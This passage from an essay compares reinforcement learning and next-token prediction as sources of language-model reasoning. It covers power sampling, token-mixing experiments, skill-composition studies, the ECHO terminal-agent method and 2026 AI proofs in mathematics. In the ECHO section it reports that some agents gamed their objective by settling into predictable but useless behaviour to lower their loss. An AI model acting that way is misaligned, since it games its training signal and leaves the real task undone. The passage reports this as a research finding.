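Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open with A, which leads to one complete answer with a probability of 0.4, or with B, which leads to three complete answers with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.4 and 0.6, and picks B about 69% of the time. Karan and Du's method squares the probabilities of the complete answers. A then has a weight of 0.16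 and B has 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the method picks A about 57% of the time. It favours openings that lead to one very probable answer over openings that lead to several less probable ones, so its choice of opening depends partly on how the answer can continue.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates. It writes some text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. On mathematics, programming and science questions, Karan and Du report that three small models sampled this way nearly matched versions trained with GRPO, and beat them on some tasks unlike those used in training. The sampled answers also stayed more varied. Since the method uses no rewards and changes no parameters, its successes come from next-token prediction alone.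 It takes a lot of extra computation, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) found much smaller gains from sampling. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, then tried to reproduce the improvement by changing only how the base model generates text. On MATH-500, a set of fairly easy competition problems, Karan and Du's method raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On 120 harder problems from the AIME, a version of the method that resampled only at likely decision points gave no improvement.

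In the main test, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the trained model side by side. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

| Method, on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
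| Power sampling at likely decision points | 9.8% | none |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word, "Alright", produced a third of the gain. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this opening to text in Qwen3's training data. The word probably prompts the base model to continue with the kind of text in which somebody works carefully through a problem. That part of the gain is good evidence that pretraining had already taught the skill. But for a model of this generation, it is quite possible that other models trained by reinforcement learning wrote that training text, in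 which case the skill may not have come from human writing.

The rest of the gain came from later choices, where the base model's own preferences were a poor substitute for the trained model's. Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices in each. The base model could carry out the work between those choices but often failed to choose the right next step. Both sides can cite this result, because the trained model relied on skills it had learned from prediction but learned when to use them through reinforcement learning, which is a large part of knowing how to solve a hard problem.

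With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 40% of the AIME problems and the base model 30%, so the crossover that Yue and colleagues describe takes more than 16 attempts, if it happens here at all. At 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models did best, solving 67.5% against the trained model's 61.4%. The loss of variety therefore seems to be a side effect of the training that developers might avoid while keeping most of the gain. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the mixture runs both models for every token.

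### Whether training can combine old skills into new ones

Those who disagree point to longer and better-designed training. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt the researchers made. However, the starting model had itself learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, so this isn't a clean comparison with prediction alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training that moves from easier problems to harder ones. There is good reason to expect this to work, since a model that masters the easier problems may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones, which gives the algorithm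 successes to reinforce.

Another way to look for new abilities is to test combinations of old ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training on these pairs also improved models' accuracy on chains of three, which the training had not included. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% on these chains, compared with 40% for the same model trained on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

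The improvement could come from greater reliability on single problems, without any new skill at combining them. If the problems in a chain are equally hard and errors are independent, a rise from 40% to 69% on chains of three requires a rise only from about 74% to 88% on single problems. However, *Composition-RL* also cites a controlled experiment with artificial tasks in which training on combinations did produce new reasoning skills.

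Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked more closely at what a model combines in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. Their task was Countdown, in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 40, one solution is (7 − 2) × (5 + 3). After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than any in training and write expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions like this one first and continued to have trouble with ones nested to the right, such as 7 × (5 + (3 − 2)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to choose the final operation before writing the part in parentheses. The star-shaped graphs posed a similar problem.

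*OMEGA* (2025) reports less success. Reinforcement learning greatly improved models' accuracy on single mathematical skills, often to above 69%, but it didn't help with some combinations of skills, such as problems that required both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a different strategy from the one in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These studies suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities a step or two beyond what it could already do, if the training problems require it, but that getting a wholly new approach is much harder. All the studies used small models and short training runs by the standards of the leading laboratories.

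### Agents that predict what happens next

Some methods are hard to classify as either next-token prediction or reinforcement learning. Researchers have used rewards during pretraining by having a model write out some reasoning before it predicts the next piece of an ordinary document, then rewarding it if the prediction matches the text. The objective is still to predict what people wrote, but the model learns from its own attempts.

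Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, went the other way and put next-token prediction into reinforcement learning. Their models acted as agents in a computer terminal, typing commands and reading the output until they finished a task or ran out of turns. Ordinary GRPO trains such an agent only on the tokens it wrote. The terminal's output, which includes error messages, file listings and test results, is part of the context, but the agent never has to predict it. When fewer than 15% of attempts succeed, as often happened with the smaller model, most of the record goes to waste. ECHO adds a second term to the loss:

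total loss = GRPO loss on the agent's commands + 0.05 × prediction loss on the terminal's output

The second term is the ordinary next-token loss, which adds almost no computation because the network has already calculated the probabilities. It also addresses the objection that a model learning from text never chooses the experiments, because here the model runs a command and then learns from what the computer did.

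On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks with five attempts each, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 2.7% of attempts after GRPO and 5.2% after ECHO. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 5.2% after GRPO and 10.8% after ECHO. The number of successes was small (2.7% is 12 of 445 attempts), but ECHO also did better on three easier sets of tasks. On one of these, the smaller model's success rate was 55% with GRPO and 64% with ECHO.

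Shrivastava and colleagues then had the models predict the terminal's output in sessions recorded by a stronger model. On familiar kinds of task, ECHO, which includes training on prediction, reduced the smaller model's loss from 0.29 to 0.07. GRPO hardly changed the loss, even though it had made the agent much better at the tasks. So reward alone taught the agent which commands tend to work but did little to improve its ability to foresee their results, the ability that LeCun finds missing in language models.

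They also took a model that had already had 500 steps of ECHO and trained it without rewards for up to 100 more steps, solely on predicting the terminal's output. Its success rate rose by 10 points on one set of Python programming tasks and by 5 on another, but fell by 4 on a third, where the output gave fewer clues about what to do next. On the unfamiliar tasks, they had to discard sessions with badly formed commands, because otherwise the model mostly learned to predict its own mistakes. With a weight on prediction of 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents settled into behaviour whose results were easy to predict but no longer useful. An agent's actions affect the data it is trained to predict, so it can reduce its loss by making its surroundings more predictable. A base model can't do this because its training text is fixed.

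### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest systems have gone well beyond the problems in these experiments. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In September, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with help from OpenAI's models, asked whether the company had trained on his drafts. He says he got no answer, in the statement Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The proof is correct either way, but if OpenAI did train on his drafts, the system may have found less of it for itself.

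On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which each unknown is a position on a clock with p hours. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for one unknown determines all the others connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured that when some assignment satisfies only 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It follows that, for many practical problems, no efficient algorithm can improve on the approximations people already use unless P = NP.

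In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper horribly written and its central construction "some alien craziness". Proofs of this kind encode a possible solution so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Earlier attempts used two standard codes and got stuck. The AI's proof uses a new code, which Moshkovitz later described as one of those two, a Hadamard code, with an added test for noise. The proof checker Lean had already verified the result, and over the following weeks Moshkovitz worked through the proof with Khot and other experts. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), Aaronson lists her three-hour lecture on the new code and how it avoids the obstacles that stopped the old ones.

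This refutes the claim that a system built on a pretrained predictor can't go beyond known results. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks only blend nearby examples, because the specialists who knew all the nearby examples didn't recognise the code. The system also succeeded without making an astronomical number of attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.

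OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the model's training, so it is unclear how much of this came from prediction. The company's researchers had already given different descriptions of an earlier model, which produced elite-level proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sébastien Bubeck, quoted by Willison, called it "a next-word prediction machine". Alexander Wei, quoted in The Decoder's *openai claims a breakthrough in llm reasoning on complex math problems*, credited new work on general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering. Both descriptions can be true, since Bubeck was describing how the model writes and Wei how it learned. Silver and Sutton, who doubted that imitation could produce the next theorem, can therefore regard the 2026 proofs as support for their view.

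Software around the model can also contribute to a result. In November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The company found the proof with its own research system, which used an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. Aaronson writes that he doesn't know which parts of the work came from the system and which from the model.

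A laboratory could learn more by giving the base model the same problems, with the same software, proof checker and computing budget. Proving even a few of the theorems would be the strongest evidence yet for prediction alone. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a base model that found no proof in a thousand attempts might find one in a billion, and people would still disagree about whether it had been able to prove the theorem before.
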